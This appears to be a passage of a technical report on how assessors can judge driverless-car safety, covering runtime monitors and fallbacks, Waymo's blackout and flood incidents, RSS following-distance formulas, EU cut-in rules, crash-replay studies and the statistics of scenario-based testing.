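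The evidence for adaptive margins is more limited. Gibbs and Candès showed that they worked on share prices, including Fannie Mae's during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed margin failed. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), a robot moving among pedestrians used adaptive margins with a 90% target, but coverage could temporarily fall below the target in unfamiliar conditions. The designers also capped the margins so that the robot could still move, which removed the formal guarantee. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) starts with the widest permitted margin while data is scarce and narrows it later. In the paper's case study, growing prediction errors triggered a safety fallback early enough to avoid a collision.

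### A second channel that checks the first

A measure of the system's uncertainty is useful only if something in the car acts on it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which one channel drives the car by proposing a path and a speed. A runtime monitor checks the proposal and the intermediate results that led to it. A selector then approves the proposal, rejects it, or hands control to a fallback channel that only has to bring the car to a safe state.

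This design is attractive because the monitor and the fallback can be much simpler than the main channel. Checking that a path stays clear of every detected object is easier than planning a good path through traffic, and engineers can test a controlled stop more thoroughly than a drive across a city. But the monitor must not depend on the same information as the channel it checks. If it takes its list of objects from the main perception software, it will approve a path through a cyclist the software missed.

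A monitor can fail by allowing a dangerous plan or by stopping a safe one. Even rare false alarms add up when checks are frequent. A monitor that checks a car's plans ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, it intervenes needlessly 3.6 times an hour. The table extends this calculation to 3,000 cars, roughly Waymo's fleet in March 2026, assuming all of them are driving.

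| False alarms | Per car | Across 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 3.6 an hour | 10,800 an hour |
| 1 in 1 million checks | one every 28 hours | 108 an hour |
| 1 in 100 million checks | one every 2,778 hours | about 1 an hour |

Each false alarm may mean a sudden stop in front of somebody who had no reason to expect one. False alarms also far outnumber real ones. If the main channel proposes a dangerous plan once in 100 hours, a monitor with the highest false-alarm rate in the table produces 360 false alarms for each real one.

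Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the car reacts. This would almost eliminate false alarms if the alarms were independent, but a reflection that triggers one will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels about six metres.

False alarms are also hard to identify. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless or it may have prevented one. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, using the recorded inputs and a model of how other road users would have behaved. The reliability of the result depends on how accurate that model is.

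### Where a car should stop

When a car cannot safely continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop on the shoulder. The name can mislead, because the remaining risk depends on where the car is. A driver coming up behind it on a 65 mph freeway needs four times as far to stop as on a 25 mph side street, and she hits much harder if she fails to brake. Drivers on side streets also expect stopped delivery vans and can steer around them slowly. A passenger can step onto the pavement there, but on the freeway she may have to choose between staying in a car that could be hit and walking through fast traffic.

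On a freeway, a fallback system usually has to keep driving for a while before it can stop. If the nearest safe place is a kilometre away and the car slows to 45 mph, the fallback has to steer, watch the traffic and change lanes for about 50 seconds, possibly with a failed sensor. These tasks remove much of the simplicity that made the fallback attractive. An assessor who has seen a car stop on a side street has therefore learned little about whether it can leave a freeway.

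The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the SAE standard to set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, something a human driver would not do, is arguably Level 3 and not Level 4. This change would stop companies from treating every stationary car as safe.

### What remote staff can do in the time

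Remote help is too slow to correct a mistake at speed. It suits a car that has already stopped, but even then it doesn't always work. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told city supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to move it themselves, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Smith suggests that remote help might fail, for example, because the mobile network is down, the car's software rejects everything the operator proposes, or the company manages its queue of requests badly. Bad queue management can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

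The queue matters because Waymo has about 70 operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED, or roughly 43 vehicles each. That can be enough on a normal day. If each answer takes a minute, 70 operators can keep up with 50 requests a minute. But if 700 cars ask for help in the same minute, the last one waits nine minutes for an operator.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote operator a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

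*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. KQED reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled for two minutes or more. The Voice of San Francisco gives almost 1,600 stoppages, so the figures may count some cars more than once. On either figure, there was roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed.

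SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, lists the consequences. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, though Waymo counted 62. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 would require an answer within 30 seconds.

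Each request for confirmation was reasonable on its own. A car that waits a minute at a dark traffic signal for confirmation inconveniences a few people and may prevent a crash. But the same event led hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once, and the waiting cars became a hazard to people who needed an ambulance. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem, no matter how many dark signals the car crossed.

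Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively", and told the supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents. More decisive cars should shorten queues, but more of them will cross dark intersections without a person checking, so the assessor needs evidence that the cars' own judgement is good enough there. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is a start, but operators helped with an unknown share of them.

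### Floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Bad weather usually raises doubt by degrading the sensors, but here the sensors and perception software had worked. The planned response was wrong, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

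Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flood risk was high. Restricting where and when cars drive is often the best response to doubt that engineers can't yet resolve, because the car never has to make the difficult decision. However, Waymo's restrictions depended on forecasting where the water would be, and the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

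On November 18, several Waymo cars stopped during a storm in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, causing traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping was probably better than driving into the water, but it left other people stuck behind the cars. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day. Five days later, it paused the service before the next storm and exceptionally high tides arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing early means fewer rides, but it lets the cars park while the streets are still dry.

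A car may also need to recognise that it is already in the wrong place. Waymo's remedy for its failures in freeway construction zones includes software to detect when the car is inside one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

### What an assessor should ask to see

Anyone deciding whether to rely on the system should first ask the company for the margins of error on its forecasts and how often the actual outcomes fell within them, with separate figures for night, rain, intersections and each city. The company should also say how many separate drives the figures come from and which version of the software made the forecasts. If an older version's margins held 95% of the time overall, that is little evidence of how often the current version's margins will hold in rain.

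The assessor should also test the car on things that its builders deliberately kept out of the training data. The record of each test should show when the car's measured uncertainty rose, how far away the hazard was then, and what the car did next. These details are needed because the car in the April flood would have passed a test that checked only detection.

Logs from the runtime monitor should list false alarms and missed dangers separately, with the reason for each verdict. Salako and Muhammad show that a log which counts failures without recording their type can make unreliable software look safe, even when the analyst tries to be conservative. The number of clean entries needed to support a claim is a statistical question, as is the number of miles needed.

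The company should report where every stop happened, how long it lasted and what the car obstructed, because it is hard to see how anyone could judge a fallback without this data. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet. At a congressional hearing in January, Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on unexpected stoppages, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

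Finally, the assessor should ask what happens when every car in the fleet is uncertain at once. Koopman said in comments carried by LexisNexis that, after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo could produce part of that proof without putting cars on the road. It could replay the requests its cars made on December 20 against its present software and staffing, repeat the test with a simulated mobile network outage, and measure how many cars block a street and for how long.

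## Checking how the system copes with other people's mistakes

A driverless car with perfect sensors would still share the road with people who run red lights or step out from behind parked vans. An assessor therefore has to find out which mistakes the car allows for, how its builders chose them, and what happens when somebody makes a worse one.

### Planning for more than one future

When an automated car approaches a side street, a driver there may wait or pull out. Prediction software can represent this by generating many possible paths for the other vehicle. One method, the particle filter, starts with many guesses about the vehicle's position and speed. The software moves each guess forward according to the physics of driving, with some random variation. This produces a spread of paths, a few of which end in a collision.

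Any car in the next lane could swerve across, so a simulated driver that gave equal weight to every path other cars could physically take would keep making needless evasive manoeuvres. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, which presents a computer model of how people avoid crashes. Their model gives more weight to paths that respect traffic norms, such as staying in lane. If another car starts to cross the line, the model no longer assumes that this car will obey the norms and allows for worse violations too.

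The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. With the same settings, it also matched behaviour in a third, where a driver fails to yield at an intersection. But the researchers had to specify the norms separately for each situation. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a model of normal human behaviour that the company uses to predict what other road users will do.

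The planner then has to decide how strongly to respond to an unlikely path. Suppose one waiting driver in 10,000 pulls out dangerously. A good plan is to keep going while staying able to stop, since stopping for every waiting driver would block the street and ignoring them all would eventually cause a collision. With a half-second response and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 30 mph needs just under 20 metres to stop. It can hold that speed until it is 20 metres from the side street, and brake if the waiting car moves before then.

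Over the last 20 metres, the self-driving car can no longer stop in time, so it has to rely on the other driver staying put. Slowing to 20 mph halves this distance and adds a second or two to the journey. There is a stronger reason to slow down for a child on the kerb than for a waiting car, because a child is more likely to move without warning and to be badly hurt.

If the software saves computing time by keeping only the few most probable paths, an assessor should check what happens to the rare dangerous ones, because the planner can't prepare for a path that another program has already deleted.

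### Deriving a safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed stating in numbers what a car may assume about other people. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

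The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose two cars are in one lane, with the rear car travelling at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at *B*, the maximum deceleration in the model, and travels *u*²/(2*B*) before it stops.

The rear car takes time *t* to respond. It may be speeding up at that moment, by at most *a*, so it covers *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b* and covers up to (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* more. To avoid a crash, the gap must make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

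*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the model assumes that *B* is larger than *b*, so the front car slows down faster. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 67 mph. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at no less than 5 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.4 metres before braking and reaches 31.5 m/s, then needs another 99.2 metres to stop, for a total of 114.6 metres. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe gap is about 58 metres.

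The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how many cars an hour could pass along the lane if each were five metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 m | 1,700 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 70 m | 1,450 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 115 m | 900 |
| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 111 m | 930 |
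| Rear car always brakes at 7 m/s² or more | 30 m | 3,100 |

A company can therefore roughly halve the gap by promising that its car will brake harder. An assessor should ask whether the car can brake that hard on a wet road with worn tyres, and whether the driver behind could stop as quickly.

### When somebody breaks the assumptions

When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS also requires the rear car to brake at *b* or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The rear car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distances with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems.

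The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the model allows. If the rear car keeps the 58-metre gap but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car hits it at about 24 mph in the worst case. This is pessimistic because it assumes the rear car was accelerating and then brakes at only 5 m/s². If the rear car had not been accelerating, it would hit at 9 mph. If it also braked at 7 m/s², it would stop with 24 metres to spare.

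Sensor errors can also make a car follow too closely. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is actually 29, the safe gap is 62 metres, so a gap of 58 metres is too short.

A car can also obey every rule and still be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that is surrounded by traffic and can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. It could rule out such a crash only by staying off the road. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and compensates for other people's reasonable mistakes.

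This goal can conflict with protecting people. When someone approaches fast from behind, the front car could sometimes escape by accelerating, but the basic following rule doesn't require it to. The designers left this out because the car might then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one ahead. Leaving it out lets the car check each neighbour separately and keeps the proof simple. The fifth rule, which requires the car to avoid any crash it safely can, therefore has to cover these cases. An assessor should test that rule separately, because passengers can be hurt just as badly in a crash that is the other driver's fault.

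### Agreeing on what is foreseeable

Setting the numbers in RSS is a social choice as well as an engineering one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what each society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers. Otherwise, a company could shorten its following distance by assuming that other drivers brake gently.

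IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks whether a car should assume that someone could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what is reasonably foreseeable from experience. For a set of common situations, the standard lists the behaviours of other road users that a safety model must at least consider. For example, a company using RSS would have to consider how hard the car ahead may brake.

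Compliance with the standard shows that a company considered the listed behaviours, but the assessor still has to check the values it assumed against how people drive where the cars will operate. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to find and validate those values. IEEE says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

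### Large gaps and the drivers who fill them

A common objection to long following distances is that other drivers move into them. If a driver going at the same speed moves into the middle of the 58-metre gap, the automated car is left 27 metres behind her. Under the 2017 rules, it must then brake at 5 m/s² for about a second, which slows it by roughly 10 mph. The braking is unpleasant for passengers and risky for anyone following closely. Once the gap reopens, another driver may move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

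Each cut-in delays the automated car very little. Once the car has restored its gap, it is about 32 metres further back than it would have been, a distance it covers in about one second at that speed. Thirty cut-ins would delay a trip by about half a minute. A shorter gap might discourage some drivers from cutting in, but it would leave the car less room when others did.

The repeated hard braking is a bigger problem than the delay. A car could slow down gradually, but then it would spend several seconds closer to the vehicle ahead than the formula allows. If drivers keep cutting in before the car can restore its gap, its builders have to justify a shorter distance or keep it off that road.

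### Which cut-ins a car must avoid

European law draws its own line between cut-ins that a car must handle and those that may be too sudden. The rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended. It uses the time to collision, meaning the distance to the other vehicle divided by the difference in speed. The automated car must avoid the crash if, at the moment of the cut-in, this time is at least

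*v*/2*β* + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is how much faster the automated car is going, in metres per second, and *β* is its maximum braking, normally 6 m/s². The car takes *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. The formula includes only half of *τ* because the brakes are already partly working during that time.

For vehicles carrying standing or unbelted passengers, the rule assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, and sets *τ* at 0.12 seconds. The table converts the thresholds into distances.

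| Difference in speed | Belted passengers | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s, 4 m | 1.32 s, 7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s, 13 m | 2.47 s, 27 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s, 27 m | 3.63 s, 61 m |

Timing starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, and the duty to avoid a crash applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the cut-in is more sudden than the threshold, the car may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing its severity, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. The rule applies in all weather. If a wet road makes braking at 6 m/s² impossible, the car has to compensate, for example by driving more slowly.

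The regulation is stricter than the RSS example for ordinary following. Unless another vehicle has cut in, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at full force. A manufacturer that assumed the vehicle ahead would brake at no more than 8 m/s² would fail to meet this requirement if that vehicle could brake at 10 m/s².

In towns and on rural roads, when travelling at up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

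### Replaying fatal crashes

Formulas describe simplified mistakes, so Waymo also tested its software on real mistakes that had killed people. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports and other evidence, without knowing that the work was for Waymo. The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72.

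They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react to that move. For the responder tests, the researchers timed the car's approach so that it would crash unless it reacted. The other vehicle never tried to avoid the collision, which made the test harder than real traffic. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result.

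| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because many of the human initiators ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, and Waymo designed its software not to do these things. A collection of human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

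The responder results are better evidence of how the car copes with other people. In this role it avoided 32 crashes, including all ten with pedestrians. In 20 of the 32, ordinary careful driving was enough, without hard braking or sharp steering. The four crashes it made less severe all involved someone turning left across its path at the last moment. The impact speed fell from the human driver's 39 mph to 13 mph in one of them, but only from 43 mph to 35 mph in another. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

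Waymo staff designed the study, ran the simulations and reported the results. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so the software may have had a clear view of a driver who was hidden behind a truck in the real crash. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level. The car narrowly avoided some of the crashes, so slightly different timing could have changed the outcome. People may also make new mistakes around driverless cars, for example by misreading what the car is about to do.

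### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a low bar. Waymo therefore built a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger. The company calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and acknowledges that no human driver is always this attentive.

To simulate such a driver, engineers have to decide when the response begins. In a laboratory, they can start a clock when a light comes on. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no such moment, because another driver may creep out of a side street before going. Waymo's model treats the response as a change of belief. The simulated driver expects the other driver to wait, and reacts once enough surprising evidence has built up against this, so the response time depends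 on how the situation unfolds.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested this model of an attentive driver on the 16 Chandler simulations in which Waymo's car had needed to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the crashes and the model avoided 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model, and did better in every case. However, the difference was only two crashes out of 16, and Waymo built both the software and the model.

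The comparison also tests only the emergency reaction. The simulated human starts at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose, so if the car approaches too fast, the human does too.

Comparing the car with an attentive driver can hide the effect of a software change. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a programme of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. One software release made the car slow down where it had previously passed, and the number of simulated collisions rose. But the change also affected when the attentive driver reacted, so the car looked little worse by comparison. The release still met Waymo's criteria, so the company did no further testing and left its testing programme unchanged. An assessor should ask for the absolute number of collisions as well as the comparison.

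A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why approach speed matters. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The police reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

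If the model is right, the car's quick reaction made the collision much less severe. But a careful driver might have approached more slowly. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, says the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Five vehicles were queuing on the other side of the road.

Braking from 17 mph to 6 takes the same distance as braking from nearly 16 mph to a stop. So a car that approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard would probably have stopped before reaching her. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution near the school. Waymo's comparison can't be used to judge this, because it assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed as the car.

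### Making the other drivers realistic

The simulated people in a test also have to behave plausibly. In the simplest simulations, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the automated car does. *AETHER* (2026) compared this replayed traffic with traffic that reacts, using four planners in 656 pairs of simulated drives. When the traffic reacted, collisions that were not the automated car's fault fell by 0.28 per drive. Of the 200 such collisions between vehicles in the replayed traffic, 98% were rear-end crashes, and the automated car had recently braked harder than 4 m/s² in only 6%. Most of them therefore happened because the vehicle behind could not respond.

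Simulated drivers can also be unrealistically aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that drivers in real crashes mostly brake as the collision approaches, whereas simulated drivers in two existing scenario generators mostly accelerated towards the automated car. In the paper's own generator, CrashSim, simulated drivers form an intention, notice the risk and attempt an emergency response before they crash. Assessors can learn more about ordinary human error from these scenarios than from tests in which drivers seem to hit the car deliberately.

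### Braking that surprises people

A cautious car can also cause other people's mistakes. Suppose it is travelling at 25 mph and brakes at 8 m/s² for a hazard that isn't there. A human driver behind it who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs to be 18 metres back to avoid a crash. If the car had braked at 4 m/s², 10 metres would have been enough. The European rules limit a related problem at junctions. A car joining or crossing traffic that has priority must not force anyone to brake harder than 3 m/s² after a 1.5-second reaction time.

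Unnecessary braking has contributed to injuries. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two test vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox. According to Zoox, one vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it as the motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake, and the other had wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle approaching quickly between lanes. Both vehicles had safety drivers on board.

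Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and their severity was low. It updated the software anyway and later filed a recall. Following too closely is a human error, but a car that brakes hard unnecessarily makes it more dangerous.

False alarms don't always lead to crashes. NHTSA also investigated unexpected braking in Teslas using driver assistance, after complaints rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. It closed the case, covering nearly 695,000 cars, after software updates sharply reduced the number of reports. Nobody had reported a crash or injury, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). Drivers of these cars could press the accelerator when the car braked unnecessarily, but a passenger in a robotaxi can't.

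The company's record of stops should therefore also show how hard the car braked and how close the next vehicle was. NHTSA obtained information on hard braking from Zoox. The agency's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users. Three caused injuries, and the fourth did not meet the threshold for a mandatory crash report.

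## Testing in simulation, on tracks and with a safety driver

The Zoox crashes happened during testing on public roads, where a car that brakes too hard can endanger other people. Developers therefore look for such faults first in simulation and on closed tracks. The UN rules call for evidence from all these settings. Sidley says authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or further tests before they accept a company's claims.

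### What a driving test would miss

The driving test that human learners take would be simpler, but it would be weaker evidence for a car because it relies on what an examiner can assume about people. A person who handles 40 junctions well can almost certainly recognise a burning van or a flooded road too, even though neither came up in the test, whereas a learned system that handles the junctions just as well may still fail when it meets a flooded road.

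The test is also far too short to find rare mistakes. Suppose a car does something dangerous at one junction in 1,000. It has a 96% chance of getting through 40 junctions without a mistake, so it would probably pass. If it then worked as a taxi and crossed 300 junctions a day, it would make the mistake about twice a week.

### Where scenarios come from

Testers therefore build a library of scenarios, each a short episode of traffic with a particular road, weather and set of road users. Crash records are an obvious place to start because they contain mistakes that hurt people. Waymo, for example, has reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) is one of several works that build tests from such records.

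Crash records leave out the times when the same situation ended safely. Recordings of ordinary traffic include those times and show how often and how closely drivers cut in, but even a huge collection contains few emergencies. Engineers also use hazard analysis, in which they go through the car's functions and ask what could make each one fail, such as low sun behind a red light. This can produce scenarios that nobody has ever recorded, but it misses any that the engineers don't think of.

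*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scenario becomes a test. It starts as a sentence, for example "a van cuts in on a wet freeway". Engineers turn the sentence into a description that a computer can read, then give each quantity a range, such as 50 to 110 km/h for the van's speed and 5 to 40 metres for the gap. They then pick one value from each range to produce a test that a simulator can run.

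### Judging coverage

A scenario with ten such quantities, each tested at ten values, has ten billion versions. If each version takes ten seconds to compute, one computer would need about 3,200 years to run them all. Testers can instead cover every pair of values in a few hundred runs, but they may miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet road and a white truck at the same time.

Coverage figures also depend on how finely the testers divide the conditions they test. If they test speeds in steps of 10 km/h, they can report full coverage and still miss a fault that appears only between 62 and 66 km/h. Even complete coverage doesn't show how likely the car is to crash on its next trip, because it doesn't measure how common each situation is or how often the car fails in it.

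DGITM (2025), a French government document, describes UN work on a library of test scenarios that aims to cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations. Testers must always include about ten essential scenarios. Incidents involving cars already in service are supposed to suggest new scenarios, so the library should grow over time.

### Learning the answers

*AV Certification* (Balcombe, 2020) outlines a scheme in which manufacturers would run scenarios from an international database and submit the simulation results. A shared database makes companies easier to compare, but it also lets them prepare for the scenarios in advance.

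Suppose a car fails in 1% of cut-ins, and its developer tests it on 1,000 cut-in scenarios, of which it fails about ten. The engineers adjust the software until those ten pass, without fixing the underlying weakness. The car now passes all 1,000 but still fails about 1% of new cut-ins. This is overfitting, and it can happen without any dishonesty. A team that tries 20 versions of its software and releases the one with the best score will also tend to pick a version that happens to suit those scenarios.

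An assessor can expose the problem by testing the car on scenarios the developer has never had access to. The car in the example would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 new cut-ins without a failure. But if the assessor tells the developer which scenarios the car failed, the developer can fix those failures too, so the assessor needs new scenarios for the next round.

The UN rules provide for confirmatory testing, in which the assessor runs some tests to check the manufacturer's. In April 2026, SAE proposed wording that would let the assessor also request evidence from additional scenarios or variations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A separate European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let the assessor use the company's safety claims when choosing what to test. That seems a good way to find a weak claim, provided the company doesn't learn the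 exact scenarios in advance.

### When to stop testing

Testers looking for faults want difficult scenarios, but measuring how safe the car is requires scenarios in the same proportions as on the road. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers often test for faults and then make claims that would require measuring safety.

They define the probability of failure per scenario, *θ*, as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its real operating conditions. If testers divide those conditions into kinds of situation, then

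*θ* = *p*₁*θ*₁ + *p*₂*θ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*θ*ₙ

where *pᵢ* is the share of driving that consists of situation *i* and *θᵢ* is the failure rate within it. A company can therefore test floods a thousand times more often than they occur and still estimate the overall risk, as long as it knows how common floods are. That share isn't fixed, since new roads and roadworks change it.

The risk the assessor will accept determines when testers can stop. If that risk is one failure in a million scenarios, they can stop after about three million random scenarios without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher. Running out of scenarios is not a sufficient reason to stop. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report a failure rate or a weighted score without statistical evidence that it reflects real-world outcomes.

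Testing hard scenarios isn't always the better way to find faults either. The table compares two invented faults, with 1,000 tests for each. Random testing samples situations as often as they occur on the road, and the other method divides the tests equally among 20 kinds of situation.

| Fault | Failures per million scenarios on the road | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that equal shares find it |
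|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 10% of floods, which are 1 in 10,000 scenarios | 10 | 1% | 99.5% |
| Fails in 0.2% of ordinary turns, which are half of all scenarios | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

Testing in equal shares almost always catches the flood fault but usually misses the turning fault, which causes a hundred times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would show up about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team can fix many of these without making anyone noticeably safer. But a rare fault matters more if it kills people, and a count of failures ignores severity. An assessor probably wants both methods, with separate results for each.

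### What a rare failure costs to simulate

Suppose the car really does crash in one random scenario in a million. If testers run *n* scenarios and each has probability *p* of a crash, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is about

1/√(*np*)

To estimate the probability of a crash with a relative standard error of 10%, testers need enough simulated runs to produce about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that means 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, these would take 1,000 computers about 12 days. After a major software change, the testers may have to start again.

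### Making rare events common

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If the tester draws scenarios from an altered distribution *q* in place of the natural one *P*, the estimate is

crash probability ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*xᵢ*)*C*(*xᵢ*), with *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *C* is 1 if scenario *xᵢ* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight *W* makes a crash count for less if the tester made it more likely.

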